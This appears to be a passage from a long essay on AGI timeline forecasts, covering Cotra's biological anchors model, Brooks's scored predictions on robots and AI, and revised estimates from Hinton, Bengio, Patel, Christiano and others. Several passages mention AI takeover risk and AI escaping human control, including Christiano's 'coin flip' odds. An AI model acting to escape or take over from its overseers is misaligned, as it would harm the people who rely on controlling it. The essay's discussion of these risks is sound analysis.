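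Some of her reasons came from events. AI had kept improving with scale when it might have stalled, and it had beaten forecasters' expectations on several benchmarks. She had also underestimated how much computation a dollar bought in 2020 by a factor of nearly ten, and correcting this alone makes the medium-horizon date about two and a half years earlier. She also changed the model so that spending and research effort grow as AI becomes more profitable, instead of following fixed trends.

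The revision therefore came mostly from Cotra thinking harder about the question, and only partly from news about AI. She suspected that she still hadn't moved her dates far enough, because a big change would make her earlier view look unreasonable. But she also described pressure to move them earlier, since most of her friends expected AI soon and she had heard constant criticism that her dates were too late and almost none that they were too early.

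One reader noticed that the new numbers implied a sudden slowdown. The probability rose by 3.75 points a year from 2036 to 2040, when it reached 50%, and then by only one point a year until 2050. Cotra replied that AI spending couldn't keep growing so fast, so a lower chance per year after the boom made sense, though she wasn't sure how this would work out. A commenter answered that her numbers made sense only if she was quite sure the slowdown would come around 2040, and that allowing for doubt about its date would give a smoother curve.

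### Which inputs were wrong

In 2023 Tom Davidson extended Cotra's model to include AI that speeds up AI research, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. In 2025 John Crox compared Davidson's inputs with Epoch AI's data, and Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) used that comparison to judge Cotra's report.

Cotra and Davidson came close on the inputs that seemed hardest to predict, which were how much companies would spend and how much computation a dollar would buy. They therefore more or less foresaw the boom in data centers. They made a smaller error by leaving out the increasing length of training runs.

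The largest error was in algorithms, which were expected to become about 1.3 times as efficient each year but actually became 3.0 times as efficient, according to Astral Codex Ten. Together with the smaller errors, this meant that "effective" computation, which counts better algorithms as extra computing power, grew by a factor of 10.7 a year instead of 3.6. Algorithms account for about three quarters of that gap on a logarithmic scale. With Epoch AI's numbers, Davidson's model gives a date of 2030.

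Cotra had based her rate of algorithmic progress mainly on one study of image recognition, which found that the computation needed to match a 2012 program halved every 16 months. She lengthened the halving time to two or three years because she expected slower progress on a broad task than on a benchmark that researchers were trying to beat. She wrote that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other part of the model.

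In the medium-horizon example, without the limit on total improvement, Cotra's halving time of two years gave 2042. The unadjusted 16 months would have given 2039, and a threefold improvement every year would have given 2032. The study was therefore a bigger problem than her adjustment. Its task, matching a 2012 image program, was easy by 2019, and later research found much faster progress on harder tasks.

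Cotra's limits on algorithmic progress now look doubtful too. If algorithms improved threefold each year, they would have reached by 2026 the thousandfold limit she set for the medium-horizon anchor.

It is less clear that 3.0 is the right number for Cotra's model, which needs the improvement since 2020. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the measured gains between 2017 and 2023 to two changes. One was the switch from an older kind of network to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The other was a better balance between model size and the amount of training data, known as Chinchilla scaling. Transformers were already standard in 2020, so Cotra's starting point included them. Both changes also save more computation in larger models, so some of the apparently steady progress in algorithms may come from higher spending. If so, algorithmic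 progress would slow when spending does, and treating the two trends as independent would make forecast dates after the spending boom too early.

Chinchilla scaling, which DeepMind published in 2022, also exposed an oddity in the biological method. It showed how to get a better model from the same computation, which should bring AGI closer, but it called for more data per parameter. Because Cotra's model fixes the number of parameters by comparison with the brain, the new rule, applied literally, increased the computation needed to train a brain-sized model and made the forecast later. A commenter objected that a more efficient way to train AI can't be a reason to expect it later. This seems right unless there is some reason to think that the model has to be as big as a brain.

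Nobody can check the computing requirement until a transformative model exists, but researchers still use Cotra's estimates. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of how automation could affect the economy, takes a central value of 10^36.5 operations from her report, with a range from 10^33 to 10^41. Epoch AI's "Direct Approach" replaces the biological comparison with an upper limit based on how language models improve with scale. Sarma and colleagues report that it gave a median of about 2033 in March 2026. This is close to the corrected 2030, which suggests that growth rates matter more in these models than the choice between biology and scaling trends.

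Astral Codex Ten gives Yudkowsky a mixed score. The new approach he expected hasn't arrived, and progress has mostly come from bigger neural networks, as Cotra assumed. But he was right that 2050 was too late. Some critics think this verdict is too generous to Cotra, because companies now also train models to reason at length before answering, which has changed how ability grows with computation. They have a point, though these reasoning models are still large neural networks of the kind Cotra had in mind.

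The model's range of likely dates was also too narrow. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organization Apollo Research, pointed out that Cotra used single values for the rates of progress in hardware and algorithms, though she could have used ranges as she did for the requirement. This is one reason the model gave a probability of only about 8% by 2030. Including a real chance of much faster algorithmic progress would have made early dates more likely, even if the median had stayed the same.

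### Cotra's forecasts in 2026

Cotra now works at METR, an organization that tests what AI systems can do. METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a human expert would take to do the software tasks that the model completes at a given success rate, usually 50%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced this measure, cites Cotra's effective horizon length as earlier work. Effective horizon length concerns the time before a model gets feedback in training, rather than what a finished model can do.

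In January 2026 the longest measured time horizon was about five hours, and the long-run trend pointed to a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra forecast 24 hours, with a 20% chance of more than about 40. By early March she had abandoned this forecast. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reported that a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had reached about 12 hours, and said she now expected more than 100 hours by December.

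The 12-hour figure is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to test the model. Cotra relied more on details such as the model's success, at least some of the time, on 14 of the 19 tasks that would take a person more than eight hours. Like the 2020 report, her January forecast had assumed that a past rate would roughly continue, but progress was faster.

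She also doubted that time horizons would mean much beyond a few weeks. A team can divide a year-long project into many smaller pieces, even though fixing a single bug can't usefully be split up. If every long project can be divided this way, an AI that reliably does 80-hour tasks could work on projects of any size. She thought this probably wouldn't work completely, since dividing a big project well is itself a long task. To the extent that it does work, it weakens the case for the long-horizon anchor, which assumed that a transformative model might have to learn from feedback that takes years.

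METR estimated that AI progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. Shortly afterwards, in November, Cotra (2026) calculated in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* how much faster the company's researchers must be working for this to happen.

Overall progress comes from better algorithms and from more computation. If only the algorithms speed up, they have to improve more than twice as fast to double the total, and Cotra used a factor of two to three. Finding better algorithms takes both labor and computation for experiments. If the two are equally important, the rate of discovery is proportional to

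√(labor × computation for experiments),

so speeding up discovery by a factor of two to three with the same computation takes four to nine times as much labor. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, and Cotra therefore guessed that the speedup was now about ten times. Anthropic's staff had informally reported about twelve.

She wrote that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year, but she did not offer this as a new median. The labor estimate depends on a very simple model, and METR's public report left out most of the evidence that its investigators had found most informative. The extrapolation also requires that algorithms can still improve a great deal. In 2020 Cotra had assumed that they could improve by at most 100-fold to 100,000-fold, depending on the anchor, and such a limit could stop the acceleration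 early.

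## Rodney Brooks and the view that AI as films show it is decades away

The roboticist Rodney Brooks thinks physical skills such as climbing stairs are a large part of the problem. Cotra's dates don't depend on such skills, because her model counts computation. Brooks directed MIT's main AI laboratory and co-founded iRobot, which has put 55 million cleaning robots into homes. He compares AI with animals, children and the machines in films, and concludes that it has a very long way to go. He has also published a list of dated predictions and scored it himself every January since, so his record is unusually easy to check.

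### The errors Brooks sees in AI forecasts

Brooks made his case in *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions*, a 2017 essay for MIT Technology Review. The error most important to his argument is inferring general competence from performance on one task. If a stranger tells us that a photo shows people playing Frisbee in a park, we assume that the stranger also knows roughly how far a Frisbee flies and whether a person can eat one. A program in 2017 could label the photo correctly without that knowledge, but people who heard about the label credited the program with everything a person would need to know to produce it.

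Words like "learning" make this worse, because they cover many different things. Learning to use chopsticks has little in common with learning the tune of a song. When people read that a machine has learned to play Go, they picture a human learning it and expect the machine to cope with a small change to the rules.

Brooks uses "Hollywood scenarios" to mean futures in which one technology has changed and the rest of the world hasn't. In the film *Bicentennial Man*, a humanoid robot serves breakfast to a man who is reading a paper newspaper. Brooks thinks that people who fear a sudden, hostile superintelligence make the same mistake. Long before anyone could build one, the world would be full of less capable machines, some of them merely annoying, and people would have adjusted to them. This is a reason to expect warning, but it is little help in predicting dates, since the less capable machines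 could all arrive within five years.

He also warns against assuming that exponential growth will continue. Between 2002 and 2007, the storage on a $400 iPod grew from 10 to 160 gigabytes. If it had doubled every year after that, it would have reached 160,000 gigabytes by 2017, when the top iPhone had 256. Growth had stopped because people already had room for all their music. A forecast like Cotra's could fail in the same way if larger training runs stopped being worth the money, although so far spending has grown about as fast as she expected.

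The essay describes AGI as autonomous agents that operate "much like beings in the world." That is closer to Data or HAL than to Davidson's definition, which requires only software that does cognitive work. Much of the disagreement between Brooks and other forecasters comes from this difference in definition.

### The list of January 2018

On January 1, 2018, Brooks published predictions about self-driving cars, AI and robotics, and space travel. He predicted that some things would happen "by" a given date, but that most would happen "no earlier than" a given date. The predictions run to January 1, 2050, just after his 95th birthday, and he uses "not in my lifetime" to mean not before 2050.

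Two of Brooks's predictions concern something like the AI in films. He wrote that a robot that seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog would arrive no earlier than 2048. That is only an earliest date, so the prediction would still be correct if nobody ever built one. He also wrote that a robot with any real idea of its own existence, or of people's existence in the way a six-year-old understands it, would not come in his lifetime.

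A reader called Tony objected to Brooks's date for a doglike robot. Tony thought that a dog's physical agility would be hard to copy, but that its attentiveness and loyalty would not, especially since the robot only had to seem to have them. He thought people might have a petlike experience with a robot within five years. Brooks agreed that a dog's skill with its paws and mouth is remarkable. He has never specified a test for the prediction, so if a convincing robot dog appears in 2035, people will argue about whether it counts.

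In the same post, Brooks wrote that the field was less than 1% of the way to human-level intelligence and physical ability, with no real ideas about how to reach 5%. He admitted that he had made these figures up. If the first 1% had taken the 62 years since the Dartmouth workshop, the rest would take about 6,000 years at the same pace, but he didn't believe that estimate either.

Later in 2018, Brooks gave a median date for AGI of 2200. Martin Ford had interviewed 23 prominent people in AI for his book *Architects of Intelligence* and asked each of them for the year by which AGI would have at least a 50% chance of existing. Eighteen answered, but only Brooks and Ray Kurzweil, who said 2029, let Ford print their names beside their dates. The average answer was 2099, or 81 years away, compared with 45 years in the latest AI Impacts survey at the time.

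Ford's average is a weak guide to what researchers thought. The group was small, and he picked its members himself. A plain average also gives a lot of weight to very late dates. The other 17 answers average about 2093, so Brooks's answer alone made the average six years later.

### Bodies, common sense and deployment

Brooks expects a long wait mainly because the hardest abilities to build are ones that small children have. Michie made the same point in 1973 with his example of a trip to the tobacconist's. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) observes that a four-year-old can walk into an unfamiliar house, climb the stairs, and open a door with a kind of handle the child has never seen. A nine-year-old could do most of the work a delivery driver does on foot. The humanoid robots that dance and somersault in videos have practiced one routine for one floor, and a towel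 on that floor might make them fall.

Physical skill also involves common sense. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2021 January 01*, Brooks describes watching his 18-month-old grandson try to open doors with unfamiliar locks. The boy tried more or less random movements, as a learning program would, but only on the lock, apart from pulling the door to see whether it would open. Brooks estimates that knowing where to focus makes the search about a hundred times smaller. He concludes that engineers need to build some of this knowledge into machines rather than have them learn everything from scratch.

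Since 1991 Brooks has distinguished between "situated" machines, which respond to the world around them as it is now, and "embodied" machines, which have a body and feel the results of its movements. A robot face that talks and reacts to people's expressions is situated but hardly embodied. A robot that moves its limbs to stop itself spinning when thrown into the air is embodied but not situated. A robot that looks after an old person has to be both, because it must notice when the person is about to fall and then take their weight without hurting them.

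Brooks thinks companies now train robots as if they were video game characters, which see and move but have no weight. If he is right, more of the same data won't help much, because it is the wrong kind. He could be mistaken, since he made a similar complaint about language models, saying they had words but no model of the world, and they improved greatly with more data and computing power. But the internet contains a vast amount of text and almost no data on how hard a hand presses on a cup, so the same method may not work as well for robots. In 2025 Brooks predicted that the hands of robots in use would still be "pathetic" compared with human hands after 2036.

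*Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* gives the latest version of Brooks's other main argument, which is about deployment. He argues that a new research idea takes 10 to 20 years to become a solid laboratory demonstration, though hype can appear within months. Wide adoption typically takes another 20 years or more, even for software, and reshaping the economy takes over 50. His software example is the operating system Linux, which dates from 1991 but which Microsoft adopted only in 2012. When a reader asked whether these cycles were getting shorter, Brooks answered that people always believe their own time is different.

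That answer doesn't address the evidence. ChatGPT spread within weeks, although using a chatbot is a much smaller step than rebuilding a business around one. The argument is also about adoption, whereas most AGI forecasts are about feasibility. Brooks warns readers against confusing research with deployment, and people who cite slow deployment as a reason to expect AGI late make that mistake.

### How the predictions have fared

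In July 2026 Brooks settled all his predictions due before 2030, some of them early. *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (Brooks, 2026) left the dates for the dog and six-year-old predictions unchanged. The table gives his own verdicts on the predictions most relevant to AGI.

| Prediction | Date given in 2018 | Brooks's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Popular press says the era of deep learning is over | By 2020 | Right |
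| A "next big thing" in AI after deep learning | 2023 to 2027 | Right |
| Conversational agent with long-term context, in wide use | 2025 | Too optimistic |
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | Not before 2028 | Right, settled early |
| Robots in use that carry a package inside the front door | Not before 2028 | Right, settled early |
| Robot that helps the elderly with several physical tasks | Not before 2028 | Right, settled early |
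| AI with an ongoing existence at the level of a mouse | Not before 2030 | Open |
| Driverless taxi with free choice of pick-up and drop-off | Not before 2032 | Disputed |
| Robot that seems as intelligent and faithful as a dog | Not before 2048 | Open |
| Robot that understands people as a six-year-old does | Not before 2050 | Open |

Brooks's forecasts about self-driving cars were far more accurate than the industry's. He keeps a chart of 20 forecasts that executives had made by 2017. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and by his count none had come true. Waymo, Google's sister company and the leader in the United States, served five cities in 2025 and planned to reach ten in 2026. It would then have to grow from ten cities to fifty in 2027 to prove Brooks's forecast wrong.

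"No earlier than" predictions are easy to get right. Brooks predicted that electric cars would not make up 30% of American car sales before 2027. Their share in 2025 was below 8.5%, so he was right, though he admits he was also wildly optimistic. Someone who wrote "no earlier than 2100" beside every item on his list would have an almost perfect score. The list is a real test only where something arrived before his date or where he set a deadline.

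Waymo's service in San Francisco seems to have arrived earlier than Brooks forecast. He wrote in January 2025 that it "looks and feels like" the one he had dated 2032. Rather than count this as a miss, Brooks (2025) introduced a new category, "hemming and hawing," for things that appear to have happened but rely on people behind the scenes. Waymo's cars reportedly call for human advice every mile or two. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, so many cars asked staff for confirmation at dark traffic lights that they blocked intersections.

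This shows that the cars need help, but it's less clear that it makes the prediction right. In 2019 Brooks had said that services in which somebody operates the car remotely wouldn't count, but Waymo's staff give the car instructions, such as to go around a stopped truck, and don't steer it. A better defense is that his original post said his milestones were about sustainable businesses, and Waymo's revenue of about $350 million a year doesn't show that it makes money. An independent judge might still have called this a miss of about eight years. To his credit, in July 2026 Brooks relaxed his definition for the prediction about fifty cities, so that taxis with remote helpers would count against him.

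His predictions about language models were less accurate. In January 2021 he called GPT-3 a mirage and wrote that its "random rants" would keep it out of any serious product. Within six months, GitHub released a preview of Copilot, a programming assistant built on a descendant of GPT-3. After the release of ChatGPT, Brooks (2023), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2023 January 01*, told people to calm down and predicted that language models "may find a niche" but would not be the foundation of generally intelligent systems. By January 2026 he acknowledged real progress in programming assistants, which he described as a high-impact but narrow use.

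Yet language models are also the reason Brooks scored his "next big thing" prediction as right in January 2024. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2022 January 01*, Brooks (2022) had said that all the candidates so far came out of deep learning, including transformers, the design behind language models, and that he would probably have to give himself a bad grade if nothing else turned up. The 2018 wording partly supports his good grade, since it said that the key papers already existed and the paper that introduced transformers had come out in 2017, but he failed by the standard he set in 2022.

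Brooks also judged his prediction about deep learning generously. He had predicted press stories saying that its era was over, and he counted an article in *The Economist* about the limits of AI as enough. In 2018 he told a reader that he expected the hype to burst and the methods to survive, but both survived. The Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024) quotes his warning that an AI winter, a collapse in interest and funding, might be "just around the corner." Two years later he wrote that popular hype was at its peak.

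Elsewhere he judged himself strictly. He marked his prediction about a conversational agent as too optimistic because language models can't update what they know as a conversation continues over months. Companies have since added features that save notes from earlier chats and feed them back to the model, which another judge might have accepted. Brooks judges every item himself, and both his strict and lenient verdicts tend to favor the view that AI is less advanced than people think.

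Brooks has said repeatedly that he never changed the original predictions, but one date did change. In the original list and the January 2021 scorecard, the first restricted driverless taxi service in a major American city would come no earlier than 2022. In the January 2022 scorecard and later ones, the year is 2021. This looks like a copying error. It made the prediction slightly easier to satisfy, but Brooks would have scored it as right with either date.

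### Can AI do the work without the robot?

A forecaster who defines AGI as software can accept nearly everything Brooks has found about robots and still expect AGI soon, because most intellectual work doesn't require a body. A program that does the work of a lawyer, an accountant and a physicist would meet Davidson's definition even if it had nothing like a dog's loyalty or a six-year-old's sense of self.

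Events since 2018 have mostly supported this reply on common sense. A chatbot can now look at the photo from the park and answer all of Brooks's questions about Frisbees. In January 2025 Brooks wrote that AI was not about to replace scientists or eliminate coding as a job, and both kinds of job still exist. But a proof made with AI has since settled the Riemann hypothesis, and METR found that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. AI's skill on problems with known answers carried over to unsolved ones much better than his warning about performance and competence would suggest.

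The warning also applies to failure, because a machine that fails at one task doesn't necessarily lack the other abilities that a person who failed at it would lack. A person who couldn't carry a package up a flight of steps after years of practice would probably not be doing research mathematics, but a machine can do research mathematics and still be unable to carry the package.

One of Brooks's complaints applies to software as much as to robots. He says that existing systems repeat the same day over and over because they don't build up an understanding of what has changed since yesterday. The 2025 AAAI panel also listed the inability to keep learning after training as a weakness. An assistant that has to reread its notes every morning can do a lot of work, but it may be a poor replacement for a colleague of ten years. Brooks's "mouse" prediction covers this kind of ongoing learning, so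 it would be seriously wrong if a machine clearly had the ability before 2030, though he has never explained how he would recognize such a machine.

Brooks's position on robots still looks strong in late 2026. In July he reported that nobody had demonstrated a robot that can get around an ordinary cluttered home with steps, or one that can reliably do even a single elderly care task, such as helping a person out of bed. Brooks has an interest in this view, since his current company sells wheeled warehouse robots and he has argued for years against the humanoid designs that attract most of the investment. But several leaders of humanoid companies told the *Wall Street Journal* much the same in December 2025. This evidence counts against an early date for HLMI, which includes physical work, but hardly at all against an early date for AGI as software.

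The two dates may not stay far apart if AI can do research on robots. Brooks's dog would arrive at the end of 2047 if it is 21 years of ordinary work away. If half of that work is thinking and programming, and AI makes that half ten times faster, the wait falls to about eleven and a half years, and the dog arrives in 2038. If AI can speed up only a tenth of the work that much, because the rest is building and testing hands, the wait is still about 19 years. Brooks's list of what is missing includes force sensing, new materials and mechanical design, which suggests that the share AI could speed up is on the low side, though he hasn't estimated it.

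## Geoffrey Hinton and other researchers who changed their estimates

Brooks has hardly changed the dates he gave in 2018, but Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, cut his estimate by decades within a few months in 2023. Nearly all of today's AI builds on his work on neural networks, so his change of mind attracted a lot of attention. Several other well-known people have made similar revisions since then, two of them in November 2026.

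### From 2070 to "5 to 20 years"

Most of what people know about Hinton's earlier view comes from interviews he gave after abandoning it, and his recollections vary a little. Musto, writing for Fox News, quotes him as having thought for a long time that AGI was "30 to 50 years away." In a March 2023 CBS interview, which *A brief collection of Hinton's recent comments on AGI risk* transcribes, he gave the range as 20 to 50 years. In 2015, before he changed his view, *The New Yorker* reported that he expected human-level AI "no sooner than 2070," then 55 years away.

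In May 2023 Hinton left Google to speak freely about the dangers of AI. In an interview that Fortune (2023) quoted, he said he had "suddenly switched" his views on whether AI would become more intelligent than people. On Twitter he gave a new estimate of 5 to 20 years, "without much confidence."

| Date | What Hinton said | Years implied |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Human-level AI no sooner than 2070 | 2070 or later |
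| March 2023 | General-purpose AI perhaps within 20 years, with five not ruled out | By 2043 |
| May 2023 | AI smarter than people in 5 to 20 years | 2028 to 2043 |
| February 2024 | 50% chance of AI smarter than people within 20 years | Median of 2044 |
| June 2026 | AI better than the best mathematicians within 10 years, and at Einstein's level within about 20 | By 2036 and about 2046 |
| November 2026 | AI smarter than people perhaps within 10 years | By 2036 |

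The 2024 figure comes from Hinton's Romanes Lecture at Oxford, as Analytics India Magazine reported. It doesn't fit well with his 2023 range. If he thought AI would very probably overtake people in 5 to 20 years, he should have put the chance within 20 years well above 50%. He may have become more cautious after 2023, or he may not have meant the range very precisely.

After the large revision of 2023, Hinton's forecasts kept the figure of 20 years for three years, so the date they implied moved later. The forecasts had different targets, however, and Einstein's level is a high one. In the June interview with Fortune (2026), he also predicted that AI would surpass the best mathematicians within a decade. That prediction already looks cautious, because a proof made with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis five months later.

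Hinton's latest figure comes from November 2026. *Nobelprisvindende professor advarer* (Sanganee, 2026) quotes him as saying that he had been telling people AI might overtake them within 10 years, and then heard the researcher Paul Christiano say it might happen within 18 months. Hinton called this frightening but didn't adopt 18 months as his own estimate. He did concede that week that superintelligence is closer than he had ever believed, according to *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026). *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming* (Kennedy, 2026) reports that he also thinks AI able to develop its own successor without human help is close.

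### Why Hinton changed his mind

For years Hinton believed that neural networks were inferior to the brain. Smithsonian Magazine's *The ‘Godfather of A.I.’ Now Warns of Its Dangers* reports that he changed his mind after seeing how far AI had come in five years. One Google model could explain why a joke was funny, which he had long considered a sign of real understanding. GPT-4 impressed him even more. He estimated that it held hundreds of times more knowledge than any one person, although it had at most about a trillion connections and the brain has about 100 trillion. He said these networks might have a better way of learning than the brain.

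A weakness of the comparison is that GPT-4 was also trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. A person learns to talk and reason from a tiny fraction of that text, so in this respect the brain is still the better learner.

Hinton also argues that copies of a neural network can share what they learn much faster than people can. A company can run thousands of identical copies and give each one different data. Each copy computes changes to its connections, and the system applies the average of those changes to all of them, so every copy benefits from data that only one has processed. People can't do this because no two brains have the same wiring, so they have to teach one another through language. A sentence carries perhaps a hundred bits of information, while copies of a large model can exchange a trillion numbers at a time. Hinton told BNN Bloomberg (2024) that in the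 spring of 2023 he began to realize digital intelligence might be "a lot better form of intelligence."

This is a good reason to think that machines would not stop at the human level, but a weaker reason to expect them to reach it soon. Companies had been training networks on many machines at once for about a decade, so Hinton had recognized the importance of a fact he already knew.

The number of connections matters more to the date, because if a network much smaller than the brain is enough for AGI, training takes less computation than Cotra assumed. But in her medium-horizon example, cutting the computation needed by a factor of a hundred moves the date only about five years earlier. Hinton's revision was several times larger than that, so most of it must have come from his general impression of what the models could do.

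### The radiologists

Hinton has also made a famous forecast that was too early. At a conference in Toronto in November 2016, he said that "people should stop training radiologists now." He thought it was obvious that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years, though he added that it might take ten.

Both deadlines have now passed. Software has become good at finding certain problems in certain kinds of scan, but hospitals still employ radiologists and want more of them. The Mayo Clinic's radiology staff grew by 55% between 2016 and 2025. Hinton told the *New York Times* in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

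Within about a year, Hinton had said that human-level AI was at least 55 years away and that radiologists had five years left. He now considers the first forecast much too late, and the second was clearly too early. He could err in both directions because he was judging different things. Besides reading scans, radiologists talk to other doctors, choose which scans to do and take legal responsibility for the result, and a hospital has to approve, buy and trust any program that replaces them. Hinton generalized from one task to a whole occupation, which is the error Brooks warns about. His AGI forecast assumed that general ability would have to wait for new ideas, but much of it came from training larger networks on more text.

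### Four more revisions

Yoshua Bengio, of the University of Montreal, shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honor, with Hinton and Yann LeCun. François Chollet is a software engineer who designed a well-known test of machine reasoning. Dwarkesh Patel interviews AI researchers on his podcast, and Paul Christiano heads the Alignment Research Center, which studies how to keep AI under human control.

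| Person | Earlier view | Later view |
|---|---|---|
| Bengio | Human-level AI decades or even centuries away (before 2023) | A few years to a few decades (July 2023) |
| Chollet | AGI in about 10 years (before 2025) | About 5 years (August 2025) |
| Patel | Even chance by 2032 of AI that learns on the job as people do (June 2025) | Superintelligence by 2030 (November 2026) |
| Christiano | 15% chance by 2030 and 40% by 2040 of AI that could build a Dyson sphere (October 2023) | About a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year, if development doesn't slow (November 2026) |

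Bengio told a US Senate committee that he and other leading scientists had revised their estimates after the leap made by systems like ChatGPT. He thought the main ability still missing was slow, deliberate reasoning. The following year, companies released models trained to reason at length, which supported his revision. *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September 2026 he and Hinton joined scientists from OpenAI and Anthropic in warning that automating AI research could set off an intelligence explosion. A definition of AGI that he co-wrote in 2025 is the best guide to what could move him back toward later dates. It scores models on ten kinds of ability. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 a little under 60%, with zero for storing long-term memories. If the memory score stayed near zero for years, he would have reason to reconsider.

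Chollet halved his estimate of the time to AGI some time after a model did well on a test he had designed. In 2019 he published ARC, a set of colored-grid puzzles, each with a new rule that the solver has to work out from a few examples. Ordinary people find most of them easy. For five years language models hardly scored at all, which supported his view that they reused memorized patterns and couldn't adapt to new problems. In December 2024 OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 76%, and Chollet concluded that such models had some real ability to adapt. He has said he would recognize AGI when nobody could invent tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI.

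Patel argued in June 2025 that AGI was not imminent because models don't learn on the job. He compared using them to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after the first mistake and writing notes for the next one, which he said could never be good enough to play from.

Seventeen months later, Patel (2026) wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that early in the year he would have put superintelligence at least "the better part of a decade" away. He now expected AI as good as the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and perhaps within months. He thought such systems would compress so much progress into one year that AI would match the best experts in every field by 2030, and plausibly in 2027. He based this on AI's recent progress in fields where answers can be checked, such as mathematics, and on signs that AI was already speeding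 up AI research.

In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel answers a reader who uses AI at work every day and sees nothing like what he describes. Patel still argues that the missing learning abilities limit how useful the models are, and he says that people who expect GPT-6 to automate all white-collar work are wrong. But he used to think that AI would need to learn on the job before it could change much, and he now thinks it can master AI research first and the remaining abilities will follow quickly.

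The argument depends on AI research being enough like mathematics. Software can check a formal proof quickly, but finding out whether a new training method works on a large model can take weeks and cost millions of dollars. If such experiments limit how fast AI research moves, 2030 is too early. Patel's intermediate claim, that AI should match the best human researchers by the end of 2028, can be tested sooner.

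Christiano's revision is the largest of the four. His 2023 forecast was for AI well beyond AGI, capable of building a Dyson sphere, a structure that captures most of a star's energy. In the interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), he told Patel that within a year there might be systems "much better than humans at almost everything." *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) lists what changed Christiano's view, including hundreds of mathematical results from OpenAI and Anthropic systems in about a month and METR's report on the pace of research at Anthropic. Christiano joined the board of OpenAI's foundation shortly before these interviews, but said he was speaking as a private citizen.

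Carlsmith's rule gives a rough idea of how surprising this revision is. In a lecture that *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes, Christiano said that if development continues as fast as possible, an AI takeover within three years is "something like a coin flip." That implies at least a 50% chance, on that path, of AI that people can't control by the end of 2029. If that is about as high a bar as the one he used in 2023, his probability has risen from 15% to at least 50%. Under the rule, he should have given a rise that large no more than a 30% chance in 2023, but a careful forecaster could still have to revise this much.

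His one-year forecast will be hard to refute because it gives a two-in-three chance that superintelligence won't exist by November 2027. It also assumes that companies won't slow down, though he wants them to. Evidence of a slower pace would be more informative than the date itself. Patel asked him about one possible sign, slower revenue growth at AI companies, even though METR found that progress had doubled.

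### LeCun, Ng and Karpathy

Some equally prominent researchers have given longer estimates, though some of these are shorter than people assume. LeCun was the chief AI scientist at Meta until late 2025, when he left to start a company that builds "world models," systems that learn from video and other sensory data to predict what will happen around them. He disagrees with Hinton much more about the method and the danger than about the date. He thinks language models will not lead to human-level AI, but in October 2024 he said that his own approach might get there in several years to a decade.

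Andrew Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research team, comes closest to the 25-year forecast. He has said that AGI is many decades away, or may take even longer, and that people who announce it sooner have usually lowered the standard. At the end of 2025 he proposed a test that would settle for him whether an AI is AGI. A judge would give the AI several days of remote work, with a computer, a web browser and video calls, and the AI would have to do it as well as a skilled person. The test covers only work that can be done at a computer, so it is an easier target than HLMI, and current agents already do some of that work.

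Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, told Patel in October 2025 that AGI was about a decade away. He had led work on self-driving cars at Tesla for five years, and learned there that going from 90% reliability to 99% takes about as much work as going from 99% to 99.9%. An impressive demonstration may therefore be only the first of many steps that each take the same amount of work. He also complained that AI agents couldn't keep learning and weren't very good at using computers. Four months later he wrote that coding agents basically didn't work before December and basically worked now. He was talking about programming, but such a fast change is hard to reconcile with the idea that each step takes as much work as the last.

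### Evidence or a strong impression?

A single impressive system shows how far AI has come, but forecasting a date also requires knowing how fast it is advancing or what obstacles remain. By this standard Chollet had the best reason to revise, since he had named an obstacle, published a test for it and watched a model do well on it. Bengio had also named an obstacle, but he revised before it had weakened. Hinton had watched five years of progress, which is some evidence about speed, but he never explained how he got from there to "5 to 20 years." He was right to warn that he had little confidence in that estimate.

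Patel and Christiano cite evidence about speed from many results rather than one model. Their revisions aren't independent, however, because both rely on the same report and largely the same series of mathematical discoveries. Other people then revised their estimates partly because of them. Hinton took his alarm about 18 months from Christiano's lectures. The mathematician Olle Häggström was already shortening his timelines when he heard the interview, and he writes in *Timelines are getting crazy short* (Häggström, 2026) that it added "further fuel." An expert's opinion deserves some weight, but treating these four revisions as separate evidence means counting some of the evidence more than once.

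The culture around the leading companies may add to this. In *Where I stand on RSI*, Lambert (2026) argues that San Francisco's competitive AI scene amplifies every worry, and recalls that the main risks people warned about in 2023 and 2024 didn't appear when predicted. Lambert wrote this in September, before METR published its findings, which are harder to attribute to the mood in San Francisco because they came from evaluators with access to a company's internal data.

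Zvi Mowshowitz makes nearly the opposite complaint in *Quickly, There’s No Time* (2026). He agrees with the direction of the November revisions but thinks people should have made many of them months earlier. Anthropic and OpenAI had already described how fast their work was going, and he asks what anyone expected METR to find. Nordhaus found the same slowness in economic forecasters. The complaint is fair to people who needed METR to confirm what the companies had said, but less fair to those reacting to the mathematics, much of which was only weeks old.

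Mowshowitz also worries that some people now go too far and treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome. He puts the chance of an AI that can fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and says he would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028.

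## The 2025 argument that AGI is still 30 years away

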